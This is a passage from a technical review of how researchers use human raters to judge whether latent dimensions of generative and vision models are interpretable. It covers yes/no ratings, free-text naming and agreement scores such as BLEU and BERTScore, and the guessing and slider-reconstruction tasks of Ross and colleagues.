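Two assessors rated each direction, so its score could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. This coarseness affects an average over many directions less. The averages ranged from 0.28 for CelebA faces to 0.52 for MNIST.

The bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. Zhang and colleagues explain that they could not repeat the comparisons with fixed random directions or directions along single dimensions, because these would push the samples away from realistic images. This is understandable, but it makes the scores hard to judge. The face score of 0.28 is close to what random directions achieved on the face GAN. Because the models and questions differ, this doesn't show that the learned diffusion directions were no better than random ones, but the study's results don't rule it out.

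### Looser questions and preference votes

Other researchers asked people about directions without requiring consistency or a single factor. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) presents SeFa, which calculates directions directly from a GAN's weights. Ten annotators looked at 50 directions for each of three groups of layers, and counted how many caused an obvious change and how many were meaningful. For the top layers of a model trained on street scenes, the paper reports 15 directions with an obvious change and 36 meaningful ones. The two labels are probably swapped, since it is hard to see how a direction could be meaningful without a visible change, and other rows show the same pattern. If so, the annotators found fewer than half of the obvious changes meaningful.

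The *LatentCLR* study put similar questions to 100 crowd workers, who could answer yes, maybe or no. They judged 32 BigGAN directions on pictures of a bulbul, a songbird, with the original image in the middle and a shifted version on either side. The study reported that participants found 82% of the directions meaningful and saw an obvious change in 80.59%. These percentages match the share of directions that did not receive a "no", so they count "maybe" as agreement, and the two figures seem to be swapped. On average, participants gave a plain "yes" to the question about meaning for 14.37 of the 32 directions, or about 45%.

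Neither study reports a random baseline. The 0.19 for random BigGAN directions can't fill the gap, because those assessors had to answer stricter questions.

In a preference vote, raters choose the better of two results, so they don't need an absolute threshold. In the SeFa study, users judged which method changed a given attribute more adequately, and chose SeFa over GANSpace, an earlier method, by 59% to 41%. They were still judging control over a particular attribute, unlike raters in more recent votes on diffusion models.

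*SliderSpace* (2025) presents a method that breaks down the variety in a text-to-image model into sliders. Participants compared image grids from the unmodified model with grids the researchers made by switching on three of 32 sliders at random. They preferred the slider grids in 72.4% of comparisons for diversity, 66.0% for usefulness and 68.1% for creativity. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the labels for the sliders. The votes show that the sliders produced more appealing variety, but not that each slider changed only one thing, because a slider that changed several things at once could also have made the grids more appealing.

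Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, ran a similar vote with 40 people, who preferred the new method for diversity and creativity. The researchers did compare their directions with random ones, but they used an automatic measure of visual distance instead of human ratings. Random changes moved the image by about 0.07 to 0.10, and changes of the same size along the discovered directions moved it by 0.22 to 0.29. This is good evidence that the discovered directions have stronger effects, but not that people understand them. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some may have no clear interpretation.

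### Medical images

Machine learning specialists can probably recognise a zoom or a smile as well as anyone, but medical scans may require different expertise. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) applied Voynov and Babenko's search method to chest CT scans. They reported eight recurring directions, including rotation, breast size and vertical position in the body. The first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, labelled the directions alone, from eight animations and then eight static images of each. Schön and colleagues noted that more experienced evaluators might have found more interesting directions, but that evaluation by radiologists would be difficult and time-consuming.

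In *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, Vats, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) studied synthetic images of the kind produced by capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera. They used SeFa to find directions in a GAN and turned some into image sequences that simulated a worsening disease. Six gastroenterology specialists viewed 22 sequences, rating every image as normal, mild, moderate or severe and the realism of each whole sequence on a five-point scale. Vats and colleagues concluded that the disease scenarios were plausible.

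The severity ratings are more informative than a single yes because they can show whether the disease looks progressively worse to doctors as the latent values change. However, the researchers had already used example images chosen by an expert to help select directions related to disease, so the study can't show what share of all the directions a doctor would understand.

The share of interpretable traversals may be small. *Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes* varied the latent dimensions of a model of eye images and found that many traversals produced only diffuse changes that were hard to interpret clinically. The paper includes only the traversals that people could interpret.

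In *Glyph* (2026), radiologists inspected images that shared a learned concept, although these were real scans and not traversals. They identified a meaning for many concepts that an automatic method had failed to explain. One concept picked out patients with severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Under the rules of Voynov and Babenko, a meaningful but entangled direction gets the same 0 as one that makes no sense, so the mark doesn't show why a rater rejected it. In *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (2022), 25 participants instead rated how disentangled and how meaningful each change was on separate scales from 1 to 5. They rated GANSpace's changes slightly more meaningful than SeFa's (3.45 versus 3.26) but less disentangled (2.46 versus 2.91).

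Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022), in *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, more broadly criticize evaluations that end in one number, including human ones, because the number doesn't show where or how a direction fails. In their example, a direction for youth in a face model changed only the age of one face, but it also changed another's smile and removed a third's glasses. They built an interactive tool that lets users look for groups of images that change in such ways.

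A yes also doesn't show what the assessor thinks the direction means. If a face grows older and its hair turns grey along a traversal, one assessor might read the change as age and another as hair colour, and both would mark it 1. The average would show perfect agreement, even though the two assessors would use the direction for different purposes.

People can disagree even about whether a dimension is semantic or visual. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) asked 570 online participants to label dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither, and kept the answers of the 432 who passed an attention check. On average, participants chose the majority label in 65% of trials. Two random halves of a dimension's raters had the same majority label only 57% of the time. The disagreement varied systematically with the type of content, so carelessness alone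 does not explain it.

The average also does not show how the ratings are distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that all assessors accepted the same half of the directions, or that they split evenly on every direction. A user would have a reliable set of controls only in the first case.

A task with a right answer can reveal misunderstandings that a rating can't. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 participants to rate how consistently a group of images showed one concept that a vision model had learned, and told them that there were no right or wrong answers. In a separate task, participants had to find the same concept in a new image by choosing one of four marked regions or "none of the above". The correct region was the one where the model had located the concept. Someone who has misunderstood a concept can still give it full marks for consistency, but is likely to choose the wrong region.

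## Asking people to name what a dimension does

Asking people to write down what they see can reveal differences that a yes-or-no rating hides, such as whether they read a change as age or as hair colour. If several people independently give the same name to the change in the same images, its meaning is shared. A single researcher labelled the directions for chest CT scans, and nobody checked those labels this way.

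Names are evidence that dimensions are interpretable only if people agree on what to call each dimension and give different names to different dimensions. If everyone wrote "the picture looks different" for every dimension, they would agree perfectly, but their answers wouldn't show what any particular dimension does.

### Choices that affect agreement

With a generative model, researchers can show people images before and after a move along a direction, or a whole traversal. Many vision models only analyse images, so researchers instead show people the existing images that score highest on a dimension. These images show only one end of the dimension, and they may share a property that the dimension doesn't track.

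Participants can answer in free text or choose from a fixed list. A list is easier to score, but free text can reveal meanings that nobody recorded, such as the "thickness" people saw in an MNIST dimension. Researchers have to clean free text before they can compare it. In *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (2026), a brain-imaging study, 38 participants gave three to five labels for the 20 highest-scoring images of each dimension. Each label had to name something visible in most of the images, in one to three concrete words. The researchers translated the German labels into English by machine and removed nonsensical or overly generic ones by hand, including "colorful images". Such rules make labels easier to compare, but they would exclude the best label for a dimension that did track colourfulness.

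Merging synonyms can change the result even more. Suppose ten people describe a traversal, and four write "bigger", three "larger", two "zoomed in" and one "closer". The most common name has 40% support. If the researchers merge "bigger" and "larger", support rises to 70%, and if they merge all four names, it reaches 100%. The last step may hide a real disagreement, because a zoom enlarges the background along with the object.

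For short labels and fixed lists, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. Whole sentences rarely match exactly, so researchers borrow scores from machine translation and text generation. BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in one description also occur in another. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in the sentence. One version compares a description y with a reference description x as follows:

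R = (1/|x|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The formula matches each of the |x| words in the reference to the most similar word in the other description, then averages the similarities. "It looks colder" and "a wintry scene" share no words, so their BLEU is 0, but BERTScore can reflect that they are related. BERTScore can also be too high, because language models often give opposites such as "brighter" and "darker" similar numbers.

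### Describing changes to a scene

Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, used both scores in a study of a BigGAN trained on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They first looked for directions that change only a few things at once, which they called layer-selective directions. A generator builds an image in layers, and the later layers control finer detail. For each layer, they took random directions and adjusted them to change that layer's output as little as possible. They also kept the directions for different layers at right angles to one another, so the set would cover different kinds of change.

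The researchers found 20 such directions for each of 64 starting points, or 1,280 in all, and applied each to images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (here, an outdoor market). Crowd workers saw an image before and after the change and described the difference in a sentence or two. One worker reported that a kitchen had lost its window, gained shelves with lighting, and looked better organised and more inviting.

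The researchers cleaned the 5,120 descriptions by correcting spelling, reducing words to their basic forms and dropping words such as "image". They also separated additions from removals, so "less green" counted as green in the opposite direction. This left 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 occurred more than once. Of the terms that occurred more than 20 times, 48% were attributes such as "brighter", 32% were objects and 20% concerned geometry, such as the viewing angle.

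These data include only one description per image pair, so they can't show whether people agree. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore collected ten descriptions for each of 600 layer-selective directions and compared them with descriptions of 600 random directions and 600 from GANSpace, which takes its directions from the main patterns of variation inside the generator.

| Directions | Different words | Different three-word sequences | BLEU (0–100) | BERTScore |
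|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 22,938 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 26,466 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Layer-selective | 3,156 | 31,307 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

The layer-selective directions have the lowest word overlap but the highest similarity of meaning. The researchers attribute this to people describing similar changes in different words. The larger vocabulary in these descriptions supports that explanation, since two people who draw on more words are less likely to choose the same ones. Random directions may have the highest BLEU because they tend to alter many things at once, which may lead people to use the same few general phrases.

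This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for better agreement is weak. The BERTScore is only 0.018 higher than for random directions, and random directions scored higher than GANSpace. It would help to know how similar descriptions of different directions are, because any two sentences about changes to a kitchen will have something in common.

### Giving the names to new people

A stronger test gives the name to new people and asks them to find the change. For this, Schwettmann and colleagues needed a direction for each word, although most descriptions contained several. They assumed that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building", and chose the word directions E that minimise

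‖WE − D‖² + λ‖E‖².

Each row of W stands for a description and has a 1 for every word that occurs in it. The matching row of D is the direction the worker described. Each row of E is the direction for one word. The second term, with λ = 100, keeps the entries of E from growing too large. The direction for "snow" is roughly what the directions described with "snow" have in common after accounting for the other words.

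New crowd workers saw an original image, a word and four changed images, and chose the changed image that matched the word. They chose correctly in 66% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing, when the researchers applied the direction to a new starting point in the same kind of scene. *Supplemental Materials for Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* reports about 61% for barns and lakes in a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, so the result isn't limited to one model.

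Accuracy fell to 39% when the researchers applied a direction to a different kind of scene. This is better than guessing but well under half, although the study describes it as recognition "a majority of the time". A direction that people recognise as "brighter" in a kitchen, where it might add lamps, may not have a similar effect on a lake. In a third test, the researchers averaged the directions for two words, such as "mountain" and "dark", and asked workers to find the image that showed both. Workers succeeded in 44% of cases, and their wrong choices usually showed one of the two.

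Among the 20 most frequent words for each scene, workers recognised attributes 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometry 47%. Nearly all of these attributes were colours or degrees of light. Workers recognised "green" 100% of the time for cottages but "wall" only 13% of the time for kitchens, even though many workers had used that word. Each single-word figure is uncertain because it is based on only 15 answers.

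Workers recognised the direction named "color" in 87% of cases for lakes but in only 20% for cottages. Yet a simple classifier could tell the "color" change in cottages from other changes 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The direction therefore had a consistent effect, but the name didn't help people find it, probably because many of the alternatives changed colours too. A direction can thus fail this test because its name is too broad, even if the direction is meaningful.

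### Names for dimensions of human judgement

Cognitive scientists also ask people to name dimensions, but theirs come from human judgements instead of a generative model. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) derived its dimensions from a task in which people saw three objects and chose the one least like the other two. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the study, points out that this task does not require people to describe dimensions in words. People named the dimensions later, so the choice of words could not shape them.

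The study's published data include participant-generated labels. Hebart and colleagues also found that people could accurately rate objects along the dimensions, which is better evidence of understanding than a name alone. Hebart (2025), in *Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior*, describes 49 dimensions as largely sufficient to characterise such judgements. *From fluffy to valuable*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, gives examples that include visible properties such as colour and shape, but also "can move" and "is valuable", which people have to know or infer. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) applied the same approach to photographs of materials and derived 36 dimensions, with names such as "green" and "repetitive", from more than 1.8 million judgements.

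In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) applied the approach to faces. They collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgements from 1,645 people and trained a neural network to predict them, which produced 22 dimensions. For each dimension, they arranged 500 faces in 100 columns, from highest value to lowest, and asked people to write one to three descriptions of the whole grid. After quality checks, each dimension had 23 to 58 labels, which the researchers sorted into 35 topics.

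Some dimensions matched common demographic categories, such as "female", "East Asian" and "elderly". Others concerned features such as a wide face, balding or facial hair. The most frequent topics also fitted the labels that separate face-recognition models assigned to the same images. Andrews and colleagues judged this match by eye rather than with an agreement score, so it is hard to compare with the BLEU and BERTScore results. The names also revealed a problem with the data, because two dimensions were "smiling expression" and "neutral expression" even though the researchers had told people to ignore facial expressions.

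### Using a dimension without being told its name

Andrews and colleagues then tested whether people could use the dimensions. The procedure, which follows one by Hebart and colleagues, worked like this:

1. Show a person the sorted grid for one dimension, without saying what it means.
2. Show a new face and ask the person to place it above the column with the most similar faces.
3. Collect 20 placements for each of 20 new faces on all 22 dimensions, or 8,800 in total.
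4. Turn each chosen column into the average value of its faces on that dimension, and average these values over the 20 people. Each new face then has 22 values that come entirely from human placements.
5. Calculate how similar each pair of faces is according to these values, and compare the result with the similarities according to the neural network.

The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.83, so people could recover much of the order in the grids from the faces alone. But this figure combines all 22 dimensions, so it could be high even if people did badly on a few of them. A separate correlation for each dimension would better show which ones people understand.

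The judgements also depended on who made them. A version of the model that learned how much weight each person gave each dimension predicted 61.7% of new judgements correctly, but accuracy fell to 52.8% when the researchers randomly swapped people's identities. The weights differed systematically with nationality and ancestry. These results concern which dimensions people use rather than what they call them, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that a name shared by one group of raters would be obvious to everyone.

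### Sorting dimensions into four kinds

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* asked participants to label dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. Using a fixed list made it possible to cover far more dimensions. The researchers extracted 8,100 dimensions from 162 vision models, grouped similar ones and chose a representative from each of 1,059 groups. Participants saw the 64 highest-scoring images for each representative, with no more than one image per object category. "Semantic" meant that the images shared an object or concept, and "visual" that they shared a property such as colour or texture.

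Behind the moderate overall agreement are large differences between the four labels.

| Majority label | Average agreement with the majority | Typical agreement between two halves of the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Visual | about 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Semantic | about 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The figures for the two halves look low partly because the groups were small. Each dimension averaged about six usable ratings, so each half had only about three people, and one different answer could change the majority.

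People agreed most about dimensions that had no clear meaning, so high agreement isn't always a sign that a dimension is interpretable. An average over all four labels mixes agreement about a meaning with agreement that there is none. Raters agreed least about mixed dimensions. Those who didn't choose "both" chose "semantic" in 44% of cases and "visual" in 42%, which suggests that many had noticed one half of the mixture. For visual dimensions, the most common minority answer was "neither" (43%), so some raters probably missed a subtle texture or shape that others saw.

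The researchers also checked the labels without human judgement. They tried to predict each dimension's values from the meanings of the object names, and separately from image properties such as brightness and colour. For a randomly chosen pair of one purely semantic and one purely visual dimension, the difference between the two predictions identifies which is which about 90% of the time. So the majority labels reflect a real difference between dimensions, even though individual raters often disagreed.

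Dimensions that recurred in many models were much easier to interpret. The share labeled "neither" fell from 78% among the least common dimensions to 4% among the most common. This fits the idea behind UDR, a metric that scores dimensions higher when they reappear in other models, although these were vision models of many types rather than VAEs trained from different random starts.

Raters who choose "semantic" from a fixed list haven't named what the dimension does. One might choose it because the images all show dogs and another because they all show pets, and the study would count this as agreement.

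### Shared mistakes and missing words

People can also agree on the wrong name, especially when two properties usually occur together. Almeida, Fracasso and colleagues (2023), in *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, studied 80 objects that people use with their hands and derived 15 dimensions from judgements of how similar the objects are in appearance, function and handling. They note that most kitchen utensils are made of metal, so the dimensions for metal and for kitchen use are correlated. If ten people see only metal kitchen utensils, they may all write "kitchen" even though the dimension tracks metal. Only testing them on objects that have one property without the other, such as a wooden spoon or a metal stapler, would expose the mistake.

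The study reduced this risk by showing its 43 participants ten objects from each end of a dimension and telling them whether the dimension concerned appearance, function or handling. They could offer up to five labels for the difference between the ends, and for most dimensions they reached similar interpretations, such as power versus precision grip. Knowing the category probably also made agreement easier, because it ruled out many possible answers. Even so, the most common label for the fifth visual dimension reached only about 20%.

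People may understand a dimension even if they don't agree on a name for it. Almeida and colleagues asked other participants, ten per dimension, to learn the dimensions without labels. Participants saw two objects from opposite ends of a dimension and decided which one a third object was closer to. They first studied 60 examples with the correct answer, then made 150 decisions with feedback. The final test gave no feedback and included 30 objects that had not appeared in training.

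Their answers for these new objects generally followed the order of the dimension. They did not do so for two control orders, one random and one based on how often the objects' names occur in text. People tended to do worse on some of the later dimensions, including the fifth visual one, so a dimension that was hard to name was also somewhat harder to learn. But they needed over 200 training trials to get this far, much more help than the viewer of a traversal normally gets.

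## Guessing a dimension's value and rebuilding a target

Ross and colleagues designed two tasks with right answers, which can test whether people understand a dimension even when they have no word for it or agree on the wrong word. In the guessing task, participants study pictures of one dimension and guess its value in a new example. In the rebuilding task, which the researchers call interactive reconstruction, participants move sliders for all the dimensions until the generated example matches a target.

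### Guessing from static pictures

For each question in the guessing task, participants saw one generated example and decided whether a hidden dimension was low, medium or high. "Low" meant a value between the 1st and 5th percentiles of that dimension in the dataset, "medium" between the 48th and 52nd, and "high" between the 95th and 99th. The other dimensions kept values from a real example.

Another part of the screen showed what the dimension does, in one of two ways. Some participants saw traversals, five rows of seven images running from low to high values. Others saw exemplars, three groups of eight examples with low, medium and high values. A button brought up more examples. Participants answered two questions per dimension and learned after each answer whether it was correct. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence and the statement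 "The dial makes sense" from 1 to 5.

The guessing task was the baseline for the rebuilding task, and Ross and colleagues deliberately gave it weaknesses that they saw in many tests of explainable AI. Participants see only one dimension at a time, have to look back and forth between the pictures and the question, and get feedback only after answering. A poor result would therefore be evidence against guessing tasks with these weaknesses, but not against all guessing tasks.

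### Rebuilding with sliders

For the rebuilding task, let x = g(z) be the example that the decoder g produces from the latent numbers z. The researchers also need a distribution of realistic latent values, a permitted range for each dimension, a distance d between examples, a threshold ε and a time limit T. Each question then works like this:

1. Draw two lists of latent numbers, z and z′, independently. They produce a starting example x = g(z) and a target x′ = g(z′).
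2. Show both examples, with a slider for each continuous dimension and a row of buttons for each discrete one.
3. Whenever the participant changes a control, generate the new example and update its distance from the target.
4. End the question when the distance is at most ε.
5. If the participant has actively tried for T seconds without success, allow them to skip the question.

Every target can be reproduced exactly, because the same model generated it from z′. A participant who fails has therefore not found the right settings.

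Participants saw the distance as a percentage of agreement, 100% × (1 − d). For dSprites, the distance was

d(x, x′) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Σᵢ (|xᵢ| + |x′ᵢ|),

where the sums run over all pixels. Suppose an image has only four pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black. If the participant's image is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the target is (1, 0, 0, 0), they differ in one pixel and contain three white pixels between them. The distance is 1/3 and the agreement is 67%, well short of the 90% that participants needed. The formula divides by the white pixels because most of a dSprites image is black. If it divided by all 4,096 pixels instead, two images with small shapes in opposite corners would agree almost perfectly.

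The second dataset, Sinelines, was new. Each example is a curve of 64 points that adds a sine wave to a straight line:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five ground-truth factors are the slope and height of the line, and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. Agreement was the share of points where the two curves differed by at most 0.5, and participants again needed 90% agreement.

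For MNIST, the researchers first rounded every pixel to black or white. Agreement was the number of pixels that were white in both images, divided by the number that were white in at least one. This measure is stricter and would give the four-pixel images only 50%. The researchers chose the target of 75% by asking pilot participants to say when two digits looked close enough.

The time limit was 30 seconds for dSprites and Sinelines and 45 seconds for MNIST, and the hidden clock stopped whenever a participant was inactive for more than three seconds. The main measure was the completion rate, the share of targets that participants rebuilt. The researchers also recorded response time, how far participants moved the sliders, how difficult they found the task on a scale from 1 to 7, and the error AUC. The error AUC is the area under the curve of the squared difference between the participant's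 example and the target over time, so it is high when someone spends a long time far from the target.

### Models and participants

On dSprites and Sinelines, Ross and colleagues compared three models that they believed they could already rank by interpretability. All three had five dimensions, and in the ground-truth model each dimension controlled one factor. This model was the formula above for Sinelines and a decoder trained on the true factor values for dSprites. The ordinary autoencoder was heavily entangled, and the VAE was somewhere in between. If a task measures understanding, people should do better with the ground-truth model than with the autoencoder, so these experiments mainly tested the tasks themselves.

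Ninety crowd workers took part, 15 for each combination of dataset and task (rebuilding, guessing from traversals, or guessing from exemplars). Each person worked with all three models in random order and answered five rebuilding questions or ten guessing questions per model. Three graduate students also did some of the tasks while thinking aloud.

MNIST has no ground-truth model, so the researchers used the rebuilding task there to compare models. Another 105 crowd workers each tried to rebuild seven digits with one of seven models, with 15 workers per model. Ten students thought aloud while using three models each. Half the students used five-dimensional versions, and the other half used ten-dimensional ones.

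The MNIST models were an autoencoder, a VAE, an InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE and a semi-supervised β-TCVAE. The semi-supervised model learned from the digit labels as well as the images, and its interface had a separate row of buttons for choosing the digit.

### Why the guessing task failed

The guessing task did not consistently favour the ground-truth model. These are the average shares of correct answers.

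| Dataset and display | Autoencoder | VAE | Ground-truth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, exemplars | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| dSprites, traversals | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Sinelines, exemplars | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

On Sinelines, people answered more questions correctly with the entangled autoencoder than with the ground-truth model. They also found the autoencoder easier, both with exemplars and with traversals. None of the differences met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance, so the autoencoder's advantage may be partly due to chance. But a useful test should have shown a large advantage for the ground-truth model.

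Participants' ratings were no better for distinguishing the models. With exemplars on Sinelines, agreement with "The dial makes sense" averaged 3.73 out of 5 for both the autoencoder and the ground-truth model. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on ratings of static pictures, although the crowd workers weren't specialists and the statement didn't cover whether a dimension changed only one thing.

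The think-aloud sessions help explain the scores. One student began by forming hypotheses about what the dimensions meant, but found them irrelevant to the decisions. Another just looked for the pictures that most resembled the example, and a third called this "blind trust" in "visual matching". Such matching was very easy with the Sinelines autoencoder because the examples with high values of a dimension often looked alike, as did those with low values. Participants could choose the group that resembled the new curve without knowing what the dimension did.

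Some questions about the ground-truth models were almost impossible because of the data rather than the model. Participants were nearly always right about shape, size and slope, but close to guessing on phase in Sinelines. Phase, like rotation in dSprites, looks the same at both ends of its range. Frequency and amplitude in Sinelines can also be hard to judge. If the amplitude z₃ is close to zero, the sine wave almost disappears, so changing its frequency has no visible effect. If the frequency is low, only part of a wave fits into the picture, so a change in amplitude can look like a change in slope.

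The layout of the traversals also affected the answers. When images are shown in a row, a shape's horizontal movement runs in the same direction as the row. Crowd workers struggled with questions about horizontal position in this layout but answered those about vertical position almost perfectly. With exemplars, their accuracy on both kinds of question fell between these two levels. Most published traversal figures use the same layout, so readers may be overlooking horizontal movement in them.

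There is some evidence that exemplars are the better display overall. On dSprites, participants gave more correct answers with exemplars than with traversals for all three models, although different people used each display. The one student who tried both preferred exemplars because the three levels were already separate, whereas a traversal required imagining the boundaries between them. The student also suspected that reading from left to right made patterns on the right side of a traversal easier to spot. Ross and colleagues suggest showing spatial changes over time instead of across the page, as a slider does.

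Better questions could fix some of these faults, for example by not asking people to distinguish the two ends of a full rotation. But participants could still match pictures without understanding the dimension. A score on such a task, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether people understand a dimension.

### Rebuilding digits

The rebuilding task did separate the models. On dSprites, participants rebuilt 75% of the targets with the ground-truth model and 15% with the autoencoder, with the VAE in between. The order was the same on Sinelines. One student identified all five controls of the dSprites ground-truth model during the first question.

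The same student noticed that two controls of the dSprites VAE moved the object diagonally. The student could describe the movement but found it confusing, partly because the path was curved, and had to experiment to get the object into place. Being able to describe a dimension is evidently not always enough to use it well.

On MNIST, the crowd workers' results were as follows.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Error AUC (thousands) |
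|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.38 | 5.60 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 5 | 0.40 | 5.87 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 0.51 | 5.67 | 21.3 |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 0.62 | 5.00 | 16.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5, plus digit buttons | 0.73 | 3.40 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0.35 | 5.27 | 47.8 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10, plus digit buttons | 0.71 | 4.40 | 7.6 |

The autoencoder and the semi-supervised model differ greatly on every measure, but the order of the models between them is less certain. Completion rates varied widely between people, and with 15 people per model, the gap of 0.11 between the two five-dimensional β-TCVAEs is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.09. The ordinary VAE, which researchers widely regard as more interpretable than an autoencoder, did hardly any better than one. The β-TCVAE's average error AUC is high because of a few extreme cases, and its median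 was lower than the autoencoder's (10.5 versus 14.5).

The semi-supervised model also had the advantage of training images that people had labelled with their digits. Its digit buttons let participants remove the most obvious difference from the target before touching a slider. All ten students mentioned this feature. The result is good evidence that a control with a familiar meaning helps, but weaker evidence about dimensions that a model learns without labels. The comparison between the β-TCVAE and the autoencoder is more relevant to those dimensions.

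The average completion rates hardly changed with ten dimensions, but the medians did. The median fell from three of the seven targets to one for the autoencoder, and rose from five to six for the semi-supervised model. Ross and colleagues left out workers who rebuilt no targets, so one was the lowest possible result, and the autoencoder's reported results are probably too high.

Students labeled four of the semi-supervised model's ten continuous dimensions "nothing", "ignore" or similar because these had little effect on the image, so this result doesn't mean that people can easily handle ten meaningful sliders. The model's reconstruction error (how much its copies differ from real images) was almost the same with ten dimensions as with five (20.7 versus 20.8). The autoencoder's error fell from 15.5 to 7.2, so it was using the additional dimensions to store more detail. Participants therefore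 had many more working controls to deal with in the autoencoder than in the semi-supervised model.

### Labels, strategies and learning

The interface let the MNIST participants write a label next to each control. The think-aloud students agreed much more on labels for the semi-supervised model than for the others. Here is a selection of their labels for the five-dimensional models.

| Model | Control | Labels |
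|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | Slider 1 | "thickness", "0-1", "closedness", "2-0" |
| β-TCVAE | Slider 4 | "add bottom left", "3-5-6", "3-5-blob" |
| Semi-supervised | Digit buttons | "number", "Digit", "Class", "digit" |
| Semi-supervised | Slider 2 | "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
| Semi-supervised | Slider 4 | "thickness", "Wide", "width", "horiz thickness somewhat" |

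The abbreviations "cw" and "ccw" mean clockwise and counterclockwise. Labels such as "3-5-6" list the digits that the image passes through, so the dimension changed which digit appeared as well as how it was written. The autoencoder had only one label for each of four dimensions, and none for the fifth.

Ross and colleagues themselves decided which labels were consistent, so the judgement is somewhat subjective. For example, "thickness" and "width" could refer to the stroke or to the whole digit. One student had a physical sense of what certain β-TCVAE controls did but felt that "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

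The students also used the models differently depending on whether they understood the controls. When they did, they chose the right control, knew which way to move it, and often needed only one pass through the list. When they didn't, they moved one slider at a time, watched the agreement figure, and stopped when it peaked. This took longer but required little thought, and one student said they could hold a conversation while doing it.

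After using the five-dimensional models, students rated from 1 to 5 how well they had understood many of the dimensions. The average was 3.6 for the semi-supervised model and 1.4 for the autoencoder. The ten-dimensional semi-supervised model averaged 2.4, even though the crowd workers completed nearly as many targets with ten dimensions as with five. Each average comes from five students, but the results suggest that people may be able to rebuild targets with a model they only partly understand.

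Participants also showed signs of learning. Ross and colleagues compared each participant's early questions with the later ones, leaving out the middle question. People always did better later with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, but often did worse with the autoencoders, perhaps because they had given up. General practice with the interface should have helped with every model, so the difference suggests that people were learning something about the ground-truth and semi-supervised models themselves.

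### When similar images score badly

Eight of the ten students complained that the agreement figure didn't match how similar the digits looked. This can happen because the formula measures overlap. If a thin vertical stroke is shifted sideways by slightly more than its width, it doesn't overlap the target at all and the agreement is 0%, but a person would see two nearly identical 1s. A thick blob that covers the target plus an equal area outside it would score 50%, although it may not look like a digit.

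The problem was worst early in a question, when real progress often didn't raise the figure. Few students reached 75% without feeling that the images were similar, so the threshold seems reasonable. But a misleading figure could still make people abandon a good strategy, and could affect some models more than others. The researchers suggest trying measures that imitate human perception, if they run fast enough in a browser.

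### Understanding or easy search

Ross and colleagues consider a rival explanation for their results. People may never have understood any of the models, and those who moved the sliders at random may have hit the target more often with some models than with others. A random searcher has more ways to miss the target when a model can produce a wide variety of images. The researchers use reconstruction error as a rough guide to this variety, since a model can only reconstruct many different images accurately if it can produce them. Among the five-dimensional MNIST models for which they report this error, the autoencoder has the lowest and the β-TCVAE the highest. Random search should therefore be harder with the autoencoder, and people did worse with it.

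The researchers reply that this explanation does not fit other results. The semi-supervised model has a lower error than the β-TCVAE (20.8 versus 25.4), so it should be harder to search, but people did better with it. On Sinelines, the ground-truth model has no error, yet people completed the most targets with it. The researchers also point to the students' comments, the similar labels and the signs of learning, none of which they would expect from random search.

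The Sinelines result is a good counterexample. The MNIST result is weaker because the digit buttons would also help someone searching at random, who could try all ten in a few seconds and then search only among different ways of writing the right digit. On dSprites, the errors fit the rival explanation. They rise from 6.5 for the autoencoder to 8.1 for the VAE and 8.9 for the ground-truth model, and the completion rates rise in the same order.

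Reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of how likely a random search is to succeed. That depends on how many slider settings come close enough to the target, which a computer could estimate by trying thousands of them. A better comparison would be a program that moves one slider at a time and keeps any change that raises the agreement figure, as some of the students did. Such a program would not use the sliders' meanings, but it might still work better on a model where each slider changes only one property. If it ranked the models in the same order as people did, the completion rate could mostly measure how easy a model is to search.

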